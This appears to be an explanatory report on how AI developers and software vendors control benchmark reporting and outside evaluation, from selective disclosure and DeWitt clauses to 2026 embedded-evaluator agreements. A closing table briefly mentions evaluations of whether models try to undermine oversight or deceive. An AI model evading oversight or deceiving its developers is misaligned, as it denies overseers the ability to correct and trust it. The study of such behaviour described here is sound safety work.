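Outsiders can't see the hidden versions, and may think them more alike than they are. Yang and Chen examined five related models that mostly got the same questions right. The correlation was 0.90 across all the questions, but only 0.46 between the models' overall scores. The overall score gave equal weight to two tests, and the smaller one, a set of 1,319 maths problems on which the models agreed much less, contributed 91% of the chance variation. The result also depends on what counts as chance, since the correlation rose to 0.92 when the researchers varied the subjects in the larger test instead of the individual questions.

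They then examined 394 pairs of adjacent models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models on fixed tests. In 391 pairs, the higher-ranked model's lead was not statistically significant, even assuming nobody had picked the best of several versions. One of the other three leads would also lose significance if the developer had tried three or more versions.

Hidden selection decides fewer rankings than Singh's findings might suggest, because most neighbouring models are effectively tied. A buyer who chooses the sixth-place model over the seventh is usually relying on luck, whether or not the developer made private attempts. But the study also shows that selection can undermine some leads that look solid. Yang and Chen did not know how many versions anyone had tested on this leaderboard, and used 27 only because Singh's team had counted that many on Chatbot Arena. Their method also doesn't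 cover developers that use each score to improve the next version.

### The capability results that developers advertise

Developers also choose which tests to mention when they launch a model. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers all 231 benchmarks that appeared in the announcements of 139 models released by 11 leading developers in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in the announcement of only one model. The most popular, a set of problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, appeared in just under half of the announcements, and the tenth most popular appeared in about a quarter. A buyer who wants to compare two models will often find few tests that both developers reported.

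Developers also described the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench measures programming ability, as its creators state, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a coding test. Others listed it under reasoning, and xAI once used it to illustrate "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

Developers created or helped create at least 36 of the benchmarks and then used them to evaluate their own models. Just over half of these dated from 2025. A developer that writes its own test can favour tasks its model does well, but it may also have a good reason to write one, because many older tests are now too easy for leading models.

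Some of the variety is harmless, because the 139 models include some that produce images, audio or video, and nobody would expect a developer to report a mathematics score for a video model. Developers may also prefer tests that suit their customers. Researchers would need a developer's unreported scores to show that it had hidden a shortfall, and Baack's team had only the announcements. Still, having 231 benchmarks in use probably makes it easier to leave one out without arousing suspicion. A buyer in Milgrom's model treats missing data as bad news, but most developers will have a good excuse for not reporting any particular benchmark.

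Buyers who look for a measurement from someone other than the developer may not find one. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected 101,843 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of model-benchmark combinations, only one party had reported a result, either the developer or an outsider. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, 94 of 181 sets of results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold.

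Readers usually can't tell why two results disagree. For 96.5% of the results, the source left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. These settings include the limit on answer length and the model's "temperature", which controls how much its answers vary. Such choices are part of elicitation and can change a score considerably. A developer that allows its own model long answers can report a high score, and a reader who doesn't know this may compare it with a rival's score from a test with a tighter limit.

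Customers depend on developers' own figures more for capability than for safety. In the same collection, developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on "agentic" benchmarks, which test models on multi-step tasks, and for 12.5% of results on general ability, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. A capability shortfall would be easiest to hide on agentic tasks, which developers increasingly advertise and outsiders check less often. However, the collection is weighted towards English-language tests and the largest models, so these shares may not hold for the whole market.

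### What developers leave out of their safety reports

None of the 231 benchmarks in Baack and colleagues' study tests for safety. Developers usually put safety results in system cards, which the study excluded, so they may still have run safety tests. But the lack of safety benchmarks in the material the study covered suggests that developers expect capability, but not safety, to attract customers.

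In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) studied what developers disclose about the wider effects of their models. They collected 186 reports that developers published at release and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. They graded each on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups of users, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. A report scored 0 on a subject it did not cover, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result, and 3 for enough detail to understand how the developer obtained it.

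Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' reports averaged 2.64. The comparison is somewhat unfair to developers because the researchers found outside studies by searching for work on each subject. Those studies necessarily covered their subject, while a developer's report could lose marks on all seven subjects. Even so, the developers' average is low, since it is below the score for a vague mention.

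Unequal performance is the subject closest to a capability shortfall, because testing for it might show that a product works badly in some languages or for some groups. Models released in the third quarter of 2025 averaged 0.82 on unequal performance and 1.36 on sensitive content, so developers gave less detail on the subject more likely to expose a weak product. Unequal performance may also be harder to measure, however.

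The study left out tests of dangerous abilities, where a developer might prefer its model to look weak. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined three system cards from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They compared the sections on chemical and biological weapons with STREAM, a reporting standard they had helped write, which did not exist when the developers published these cards. Of the 23 applicable criteria, 16 were met, fully or in part, by at least one card, and the other seven were met by none. No card gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or the evidence that would have changed the developer's conclusion. The researchers had picked developers that already disclosed more than most.

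Two of the omissions made the models look less capable. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed's team added published scores from human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and roughly matched them on the rest. On one of the six, the experts took a harder version, so the comparison somewhat favors Gemini.

In o3's system card, OpenAI reported that the model scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, the same as its predecessor, o1. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer. When the test's makers later ran a harder version, in which the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement the easier version had not shown. The makers published their recommendation to use the harder version only after the system card came out, so OpenAI could not have followed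 it.

In both cases the missing information would have made the model look more capable, and so more dangerous. A developer could have reason to hide strengths as well as shortfalls. It could advertise the results that impress customers and describe dangerous abilities in a way that doesn't alarm regulators. Three system cards can't show that any developer planned this. The cards are also 18 months old, and Reed and colleagues thought reporting was becoming more detailed.

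### Developers' reasons for not reporting

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from commercial and non-profit developers in September 2025 for their study of social impacts. One interviewee from a company said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said bias had become something "we downplay" because of the political climate. Another said the environment had become a touchy subject and "companies don't want to make themselves look bad", so they report nothing.

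These remarks are direct evidence that some developers consider their reputation and sales when choosing what to disclose. But the remarks concern bias and electricity use, and none describes a developer hiding a result because its model was less capable than advertised. The remark about looking bad was about companies in general. Ten interviews also can't show how common any of these motives is.

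Interviewees gave practical reasons too. One described designing new evaluations as extremely time-consuming, and another, from a non-profit, said there were not enough researchers to do the work. Several said good methods did not exist for some subjects. Even a developer that wants to report its environmental impact may struggle, because some companies that rent out computing power won't reveal where their data centres are.

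Only about 8% of developers' reports covered working conditions, plausibly because methods for assessing them are missing. Outsiders hardly covered the subject at all, since they would need information that only the developer has. Missing methods are a less convincing explanation for the decline in reporting on environmental impact, because developers had already shown that they could produce the figures. The average score for that subject fell from 2.25 among models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 among those released in the same quarter of 2025, though the early figure rests on only four models and the mix of developers had changed by 2025. Meta likewise reported bias tests in detail for its early models but only vaguely for its most recent one. It could have repeated the old tests, though one interviewee argued that bias depends so much on context that no adequate test exists.

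Customers' interests probably explain some of the pattern too. Developers reported on sensitive content more consistently than on any other subject, and one interviewee explained that businesses worry a chatbot will damage their reputation by producing something offensive. A developer may ignore other subjects because no customer has asked about them, rather than because it fears what it would find.

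Cost and time can explain why a developer didn't run a test, but they don't explain as well why it ran one and left out details it already had. Other researchers had published human experts' scores for the tests in Google's system card, so adding them would have taken little work. Google may have left them out to make Gemini seem less dangerous, or may not have thought to include them. Reed and colleagues suggest that the three cards may also have gaps because details of elicitation could help attackers or have commercial value, and because published questions could end up in the training data of future models.

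Developers also know the settings they used for a test, and could list them with almost no effort. *Evaluation Cards* compares 180 cases in which both a developer and an outsider reported a result for the same model and benchmark. The developers' entries included none of the basic settings, and the outsiders' entries included 16.6% of them. Some details may have been lost when contributors copied results into the collection. Developers disclosed less than outsiders, as we would expect if some were protecting a product. But outsiders, most of whom had no product to protect, also left out more than four-fifths of the settings, so careless reporting probably explains many of the omissions.

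## Software licences and boycotts that stop independent testing

Buyers who distrust a vendor's own figures can look for an independent test, but the vendor may be able to prevent one. Software companies have tried to do this since the 1980s, mainly through the terms of their software licences. Some security companies have also declined to take part in public tests. Vendors often say they are protecting buyers from bad tests, and one tester eventually admitted that its results were wrong.

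### The Wisconsin benchmark

In 1981 David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was finishing an experimental database machine called DIRECT and wanted to measure its speed. No standard test existed, so he wrote one with Dina Bitton and Carolyn Turbyfill. They filled a database with artificial records and timed basic operations, such as finding the records that meet a condition and combining two tables. They ran the same operations on several commercial products and named the products when they published the results.

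DeWitt recalled in *The Wisconsin Benchmark* that Oracle was about five times slower than two rivals, Ingres and the IDM 500, on most selections. One join took Oracle and the IDM 500 more than five hours, while Ingres needed about two minutes. That join ran without an index, a structure that speeds up searches, and all the systems performed similarly with indexes. DeWitt also published results showing that his own machine did worse than the commercial products on selections.

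DeWitt told eWeek that Larry Ellison, Oracle's chief executive, called the head of his department and said, "You have to fire this guy." The university didn't fire him. In his chapter, DeWitt doesn't name Ellison but mentions a chief executive who repeatedly complained that the researchers had treated his product unfairly.

Vendors responded partly by improving their products. According to DeWitt, the large differences of 1983 gradually disappeared, and customers clearly benefited. He believed vendors would have ignored the benchmark if it had not named them. He and his colleagues later wrote two more benchmarks, for databases with many simultaneous users, but tested only one system with each to avoid another fight. Vendors ignored both, and DeWitt later considered this caution a mistake.

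DeWitt and Levine wrote in *Not just correct, but correct and fast* (2008) that the Wisconsin benchmark had led every database vendor except IBM to add a licence term forbidding customers to publish benchmark results. Programmers call this a DeWitt clause. The account of its origin comes mostly from DeWitt and Oracle's competitors, so it is better evidence of what vendors did than of what Oracle's managers were thinking.

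Since outsiders could no longer publish freely, results had to come from the vendors. In 1988 hardware and software companies set up the Transaction Processing Performance Council to agree on rules for tests, and from 1993 it required independent audits. Competition under these rules helped make databases faster. In 1985 handling 100 simple bank transactions a second was considered state of the art, and by 1995 vendors had reached 10,000, partly thanks to faster hardware.

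But DeWitt and Levine wrote that customers could essentially never reproduce the vendors' results. Vendors may have tuned their systems better than customers could, or built special versions for the test. For about ten years, the largest vendors mostly neglected the complex queries that the council's early tests left out. Vendors that control the tests may still compete hard and improve their products, but mainly in the areas they have agreed to measure.

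### What the clauses forbid

Oracle's developer licence still forbids users to "disclose results of any program benchmark tests without our prior consent". The terms from Oracle (2025) that a reseller distributed in October 2025 contain a similar ban that also covers hardware. A customer can therefore test Oracle's database but can't share the results with other customers without Oracle's consent.

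Some vendors forbid independent testing of their products. The software company Cube compared the terms of dozens of databases in June 2022 and found that they varied widely.

| Rule on benchmarks | Examples in June 2022 |
|---|---|
| Customers may not use the service for benchmarking | Cloudera Data Platform, Elastic Cloud, PlanetScale |
| Customers may not publish results | InfluxDB Cloud |
| Customers need the vendor's consent to publish | Oracle, Microsoft SQL Server, Google Cloud |
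| Customers may publish if they share their method and let the vendor test their products in return | Amazon Web Services, Databricks, SingleStore |
| No DeWitt clause | Snowflake, MongoDB Cloud, Supabase |

A consent rule lets a vendor approve flattering results and refuse the others. Readers then see a biased selection, as doctors did with antidepressant trials. A ban on benchmarking goes further, because it can stop anyone from producing a bad result. Cube also notes that some people don't bother to test a product when they know they can't publish what they find.

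A database may lack independent results because it is slow or because its licence discouraged testing. When most vendors include a clause that discourages testing, a buyer can't learn much from finding it in one licence. Researchers have adapted by replacing product names with labels such as "DBMS-X", which lets them publish a comparison but makes it much less useful to a buyer.

### Vendors that changed their terms

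In November 2021 Databricks, which sells data storage and analysis software, announced a record on a standard test and said it was 2.7 times as fast as its rival Snowflake. Snowflake disputed the comparison and published its own figures. During the dispute Databricks removed its DeWitt clause, and Snowflake soon loosened its own terms. Olsson and Xin (2021), in *Eliminating the Anti-competitive DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking*, gave Databricks' reasons: customers should be able to see transparent benchmarks, and a vendor should treat a poor result as a chance to improve. Databricks also had a good result to advertise at the time, so its decision is weak evidence of what a vendor would do when it expects to lose.

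Databricks replaced the ban with a reciprocal clause. A competitor that publishes a benchmark of Databricks must provide everything needed to repeat it, and agrees that Databricks may test the competitor's products in return, even if the competitor's own terms forbid this. Amazon already had such a term in January 2020. Small Datum's *Copyleft vs the DeWitt Clause* (2020) compared it to copyleft, the rule in some open-source licences that anyone who shares a modified program must share it on the same terms. The blogger, who said he was not a lawyer, wondered whether the term would let Amazon publish results about rivals with DeWitt clauses.

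A reciprocal clause has little effect on university researchers, who usually have no product to be tested in return. But a rival vendor that criticises someone else's product must open its own to testing. A vendor with a weak product may therefore keep quiet, and a vendor with a good one may do the same if it has reason to think the return test would be unfair.

Other database companies followed. SingleStore's *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Greater Transparency in Benchmarking* describes the clause as an industry standard that SingleStore had adopted at its founding and never used. PlanetScale banned benchmarking in 2022 but has since dropped the ban. Dicken's *Transparency in benchmarking* sets out the new terms, which require testers to use a fair method and not to misrepresent the configuration or cost of any service they compare. These terms address the usual complaint about bad tests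 without giving PlanetScale a veto, though PlanetScale and a tester could still disagree about what is fair.

### New York's case against Network Associates

Network Associates sold McAfee antivirus software and a firewall called Gauntlet. On many of its discs and on its download page, it listed "rules and regulations" that barred customers from disclosing benchmark results without its written approval and from publishing reviews without its consent.

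In July 1999 the online magazine Network World Fusion reviewed six firewalls, including Network Associates' Gauntlet. The magazine had apparently asked the company for permission and been refused. Gauntlet did poorly, and Network Associates protested, quoting its rule requiring permission. According to *Court* (Bowman, 2003), it also demanded a retraction.

New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, investigated Network Associates and sued it in February 2002. Singer (2002), in *NY Suing Network Associates*, reported that Spitzer framed the case as a defence of free speech. The company's lawyers had told Spitzer in September 2001 that it had dropped the rule, had never enforced it and had never withheld consent for a review. But the company had refused consent to Network World Fusion, and Spitzer's office produced a licence printed that September that still restricted the publication of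 benchmarks.

Network Associates argued that such restrictions were normal in the industry, and submitted other companies' licences to prove it. Its general counsel, Kent Roberts, said the wording was meant to ensure that reviewers tested the current version. This is a reasonable concern, because security products change often, but a vendor can address it without a ban. For example, Network Associates' replacement wording asked testers to check with the company first that they had the right version.

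Justice Marilyn Shafer ruled against the company in January 2003. Her decision, published as FindLaw's *The People of the State of New York v. Network Associates, Inc*, depended on the words "rules and regulations". The company presented its licence agreement as the entire agreement, and the licence contained no ban on reviews. A customer who read both the ban and the licence could reasonably conclude that the ban came from some outside law. Shafer held that this could deceive customers, which was enough under New York law. Spitzer did not have to show that anyone had been deceived.

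Shafer ordered Network Associates to stop selling software with that wording, and to give the attorney general 30 days' notice before restricting reviews or test results again. Spitzer had asked for a penalty of 50 cents per violation, but Shafer could not set the total until the company had counted the violations. Network Associates said it would appeal.

The ruling did not settle whether a vendor could enforce an honestly worded ban in the licence. Spitzer had argued that the restriction was illegal in its own right, but FindLaw's *N.Y. Case Calls Software License Speech Restrictions Into Question* (2003) concluded that Shafer had ruled only on the deceptive wording. Princeton CITP's *More on Court Tossing No-Reviews EULA Clause* took the ruling to mean that the ban was unenforceable, but noted that Shafer had not explained why. Her description of the language as "not merely unenforceable"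 supports that reading but gives later courts no reasoning to follow.

The lawyers also described a 2002 amendment to a proposed model law for software contracts. The amendment would have voided bans on lawful public discussion of generally available software. But only Maryland and Virginia had adopted the model law by then, and the amendment protected "end-user" customers, a term that might not include a magazine's reviewer.

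### CrowdStrike and NSS Labs

In a later dispute, the security vendor CrowdStrike went to court to stop NSS Labs from publishing a report. NSS Labs tested security products and sold the results to subscribers, and it also tested products privately for their makers. In April 2016 CrowdStrike hired it for a private test of Falcon, a program that detects attacks on a company's computers. CrowdStrike thought the work was poor and complained, for example, that NSS Labs had counted legitimate programs such as Skype as malicious. While the two companies were discussing a third round of testing, NSS Labs told CrowdStrike that it would also test Falcon publicly.

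CrowdStrike objected, and NSS Labs obtained the software from another company. CrowdStrike's standard terms banned customers from letting third parties use its products and from "any competitive analysis". On February 10, 2017, four days before NSS Labs was due to present its report at a large security conference, CrowdStrike asked a federal court to block it.

Three days later, the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware refused the request in *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc*. It found no sign that NSS Labs had used confidential information from the private test or was about to reveal trade secrets. The report covered how well Falcon resisted attacks, not how it worked inside. The court also saw no evidence that NSS Labs had known of the terms banning competitive analysis. If the supplier had broken its contract by sharing Falcon, the court said, an order could no longer prevent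 the breach, which had already happened. The court therefore did not have to decide whether the ban was valid.

The court also weighed the harm to each company, reasoning that CrowdStrike could publicly rebut a wrong result, but NSS Labs could not recover from a delay because nobody would buy a report on outdated products. The court cited the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 when it considered the public interest. This federal law voids terms in standard contracts if they prevent customers from assessing what they bought. It protects individual customers, so a testing company may not be able to rely on it directly.

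CrowdStrike's Falcon came 12th out of 13 products in NSS Labs' test and received the lowest rating, "caution", according to Orange County Business Journal's *CrowdStrike’s Effort to Block Industry Report Fails*. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, said the testers had used incomplete and incorrect information.

In May 2019 NSS Labs retracted the result and apologised, saying that its test was incomplete and that it had not switched on Falcon's ability to block attacks. Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019) describes the retraction as part of a confidential settlement. NSS Labs therefore had a legal reason to make the statement, and the settlement's terms are not public. But the error it admitted was specific and would have greatly affected the score.

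The retraction is good evidence for the vendors' argument that a bad test can mislead buyers. Two years earlier, the court had described the data as "likely true" and had relied on CrowdStrike's ability to answer in public. CrowdStrike did answer, but buyers in 2017 could not easily tell whether its complaints were justified. But a ban on testing would have blocked accurate reports too, and CrowdStrike's refusal to take part in the public test may have made a configuration error more likely, because its engineers were not there to catch one.

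### The antitrust suit

In September 2018 NSS Labs sued the security vendors CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET, along with the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body. It alleged that vendors had agreed to use their licences to forbid comparative testing and to boycott laboratories that ignored AMTSO's testing standard. In a passage of the complaint quoted by the National Law Review, NSS Labs accused the defendants of conspiring to keep consumers from learning about "product deficiencies" by preventing tests that would uncover them.

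AMTSO's standard, adopted in May 2018, required testers to give vendors a test plan in advance. NSS Labs argued that a vendor could then prepare its product for the attacks in the test. AMTSO replied that a test is more likely to be fair when testers and vendors communicate, and that opaque tests waste money that vendors could spend on research. Advance notice could have helped someone spot that Falcon's protection was switched off, but it could also have helped a vendor prepare for the tested attacks without improving its product against others.

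In its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019), the U.S. Department of Justice urged the court not to assume that AMTSO qualified for the partial antitrust protection that Congress gives to standards bodies. To qualify, a body must balance different interests, and AMTSO had admitted that vendors outnumbered testers among its members. The department took no position on whether a conspiracy existed.

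In August 2019 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the complaint in *NSS Labs, Inc. v. Symantec Corporation* but allowed NSS Labs to amend it. The court said that the standard was voluntary and that AMTSO had adopted it by a vote, with ESET voting against it. The court also said that NSS Labs had not shown how much of the market the vendors controlled or how they had harmed competition, and had not supported its suggestion that licences kept it from testing Symantec's and ESET's products.

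NSS Labs filed an amended complaint in September, according to MLex's *NSS Labs files amended lawsuit against Symantec, others* (2019). The defendants again asked the court to dismiss it, and in December NSS Labs dropped the suit. NSS Labs (2019) said that AMTSO had become fairer and vendors more cooperative. In SearchSecurity's *NSS Labs drops antitrust suit against AMTSO, Symantec and ESET*, an AMTSO board member said the suit had been without merit. No court tested the evidence for a boycott, so the vendors' motive remains an allegation by a company that wanted their business.

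By then NSS Labs had softened its reports. In its 2019 test of the same kind of product, it hid the names of vendors that scored badly, an approach its chief executive called "promote, not demote". Buyers could still find recommended products in the report, but could not check whether a product they already used had scored badly. NSS Labs closed in October 2020 and blamed the pandemic, but former employees told SearchSecurity for its article *NSS Labs ceases operations amid financial turmoil* that the company's problems had begun earlier.

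### Vendors that left MITRE's test

A vendor can avoid a test that depends on its cooperation by declining to take part, even without a licence clause. MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, has evaluated security products every year since 2019. Its staff imitate the methods of a real group of hackers and record what each participating product detects or blocks. MITRE publishes the results but does not rank the products.

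MITRE listed 19 vendors as taking part in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Only eight were on both lists, so 11 of the original 19 left and three others joined. The most prominent vendors to leave were Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks. CrowdStrike did not take part in 2024, the year a faulty update to its software caused a global outage, but it returned in 2025.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025), all three prominent firms explained their withdrawal in much the same way, saying they wanted to devote their resources to developing products for customers. Microsoft had promoted its results in the test as recently as December 2024, so it had apparently considered the test worth the resources a few months earlier.

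Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, acknowledged that the evaluation took a lot of vendors' time and staff. He thought MITRE, which tries to make the test harder each year, might have made it too hard, and said it had let a yearly forum with vendors lapse. In 2024 MITRE began recording how many alerts each product raised, which exposed products that give users too many warnings. In 2025 it added attacks on cloud services. Both changes made the test more informative, and so raised the risk of an embarrassing result.

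That timing fits a fear of poor results, but critics had other explanations. Igal Gofman, an engineering director at CrowdStrike, said the evaluations had become "vendor theater", in which companies spent heavily on publicity without improving security. He worked for a competitor of the firms that withdrew, though his criticism supported their decision. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, made a similar complaint.

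Participants had used the results selectively. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025) notes that several vendors boasted of scoring 100% in particular categories. Allie Mellen, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, had warned the year before that a vendor claiming 100% was probably showing only its best results or using settings that no real customer would choose. If most participants can claim a perfect score, the test gives the best vendors little advantage, and they may reasonably stop paying to take part.

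The 2025 results gave buyers useful information about products' weaknesses. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that many products had a blind spot for devices outside the company's control, that some raised hundreds of alerts, and that Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos blocked harmless activity. Buyers of products from firms that had withdrawn got no comparable information.

MITRE (2025) promised more dialogue with vendors and practitioners for 2026, and Clancy planned to revive the forum. ManageEngine, a software company that was not in either of the previous two rounds, said it intended to take part. A forum may bring vendors back and catch mistakes in the test design, but it also gives vendors a say in how hard the test is. NSS Labs had objected to AMTSO's standard for much the same reason.

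### Benchmark bans and AI terms of use

DeWitt clauses can also apply to AI models through the terms of the cloud platforms that rent out the models. Google's terms in Cube's 2022 list covered benchmark tests of its cloud services generally, not just databases. Customers could run tests, but to publish the results they needed Google's "prior written consent", had to explain how to repeat the test, and had to let Google test their own products. They also needed consent to run a test on behalf of another very large cloud company. Amazon's reciprocal clause let customers publish without asking.

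Google and Amazon now sell access to AI models through the same platforms as their databases. A licence rule written for databases can therefore apply to a test of how often a model invents answers, unless the company has changed the rule or gives its models separate terms.

A company that runs a model on its own computers can also close a tester's account, which is quicker than suing. Once a magazine had Network Associates' disc, the company could only complain. A researcher who loses access to an AI model can't repeat the test or check whether the next version has improved, so even a term that no court would enforce may discourage testing. Some outside evaluators negotiate access with developers instead, and lawyers and researchers have proposed legal protection for those who test in good faith without such an agreement.

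Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley, in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), doubt that courts would enforce many of the terms that restrict what people may do with AI models and their outputs, such as bans on using outputs to build a competing model. Software companies can usually enforce a licence through copyright, but Henderson and Lemley argue that copyright mostly does not protect a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) or its outputs. The developer must then rely on contract law, and federal copyright law may override a contract that tries to create rights resembling copyright. Henderson and Lemley expect courts to be less likely to enforce restrictions on competition than restrictions on harmful uses.

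Developers had often seen users break these terms, but Henderson and Lemley found none that had sought damages or a court order rather than just suspending accounts. They think this suggests that developers doubt their terms are enforceable, though a developer might also avoid suing because of the cost or the bad publicity. Henderson and Lemley accept that unenforceable terms leave developers with fewer ways to stop misuse, but would rather have legislators decide which uses to forbid.

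The argument is weaker against a plain benchmark ban, because a promise to keep test results private has little to do with copying. A court might treat that promise as an ordinary contract that copyright law does not override. The Consumer Review Fairness Act could still protect an individual who accepted a chatbot's standard terms and then published an assessment, but it would be less help to a company that negotiated its contract.

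## Who controls what outside evaluators of AI can publish

Anyone who can use a released AI model can test it, within the developer's terms of use. An evaluator needs the developer's cooperation to study an unreleased model or to test a released one without its safeguards. The access agreement usually gives the developer some control over the evaluator's report. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators more freedom to publish, and the agreements announced in the next two months show how much control each company kept.

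### How developers arrange outside tests

The developer usually picks the evaluator, and the two sides agree on what to study. The evaluator signs a confidentiality agreement, and the developer supplies the model and sometimes internal documents. After running its tests, the evaluator sends the developer a draft.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described these arrangements and printed excerpts from the company's contracts. Evaluators had to submit their work to OpenAI for "review and approval in writing" before publishing it. The contracts also treated a model's outputs as confidential if the public could not yet use the model on the proposed publication date. If OpenAI shelved a disappointing model after outside testing, the testers could not publish their results without permission. Under one excerpt, confidentiality ended after two years for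 most information, but not for trade secrets.

OpenAI said it reviewed drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and such a review can be harmless. Lucas Sato of METR listed what his organisation had cut from its report on OpenAI's GPT-5: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He said none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone. He also thought the review was reasonable for a public report that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

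Some evaluators take the developer's money and others refuse it. In 2025 OpenAI offered to compensate all of its evaluators, in cash or in free use of its models, and said that payment never depended on the results. An evaluator paid on those terms may still want the developer to hire it again. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn 2026 assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. METR can afford to refuse payment, since it reported raising about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic said, when it announced the arrangement, that pooled or government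 funding would be better.

Developers have also decided when outsiders could start. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that until recently outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo, which evaluates AI systems, argues that this is too late because a developer's staff may have been using the model for a long time by then, and many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. It proposes "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the company with an employee's access. Apollo was preparing to do this work itself, so it had an interest in the conclusion.

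A regular schedule would reduce the developer's control over timing. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed whole companies instead of single models, and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically whether or not a company had a release planned. Each participant gave METR access to its most capable internal models. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. A developer that kept taking part would find it harder to skip a disappointing model.

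### The negotiations that Reuters reported

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence". Both companies cited the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent evaluators.

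Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 13, 2026) reported that in private negotiations, however, both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators working on their premises would carry trade secrets to rivals. They were discussing whether to have employees observe the evaluators and to bar anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

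Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that, according to the sources, OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted strict control until at least October 5. One source said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by October 8. Stan also reports OpenAI's reply that it did not want to approve whole reports, and that it usually removed secret details and let evaluators say when it had made large cuts. The contract excerpts OpenAI published less than a year earlier required written approval of every publication, so either OpenAI had changed its policy or it was describing how it used its rights in practice.

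Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not fit all of its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decided their own methods, findings and what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports from newer ones. METR had worked with Anthropic for about a year, yet Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto the review and to redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. Anthropic's statement and METR's disclosure can both be true if Anthropic never used its veto. An evaluator that knows about a veto may still write more cautiously, and a reader could not detect that.

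The people who spoke to Reuters were anonymous and may have had their own reasons to pressure the companies publicly. Anthropic announced its new terms with METR two days after the story appeared, so the story may have influenced them. But if the source was right about October 8, the talks had already shifted before the story was published.

### What the new agreements allow

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. The six team members use company equipment and can see internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasised that Anthropic can't veto their reports. However, Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees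 Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four evaluators: Apollo Research and METR, both already established in the field; Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies how AI models behave; and Goodfire, a company that analyses models' inner workings. All four can publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

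| Evaluator and developer | What it examines | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, including how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine oversight, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
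| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour | OpenAI approves the staff and any extra access, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a late stage of training | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' inner workings during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |

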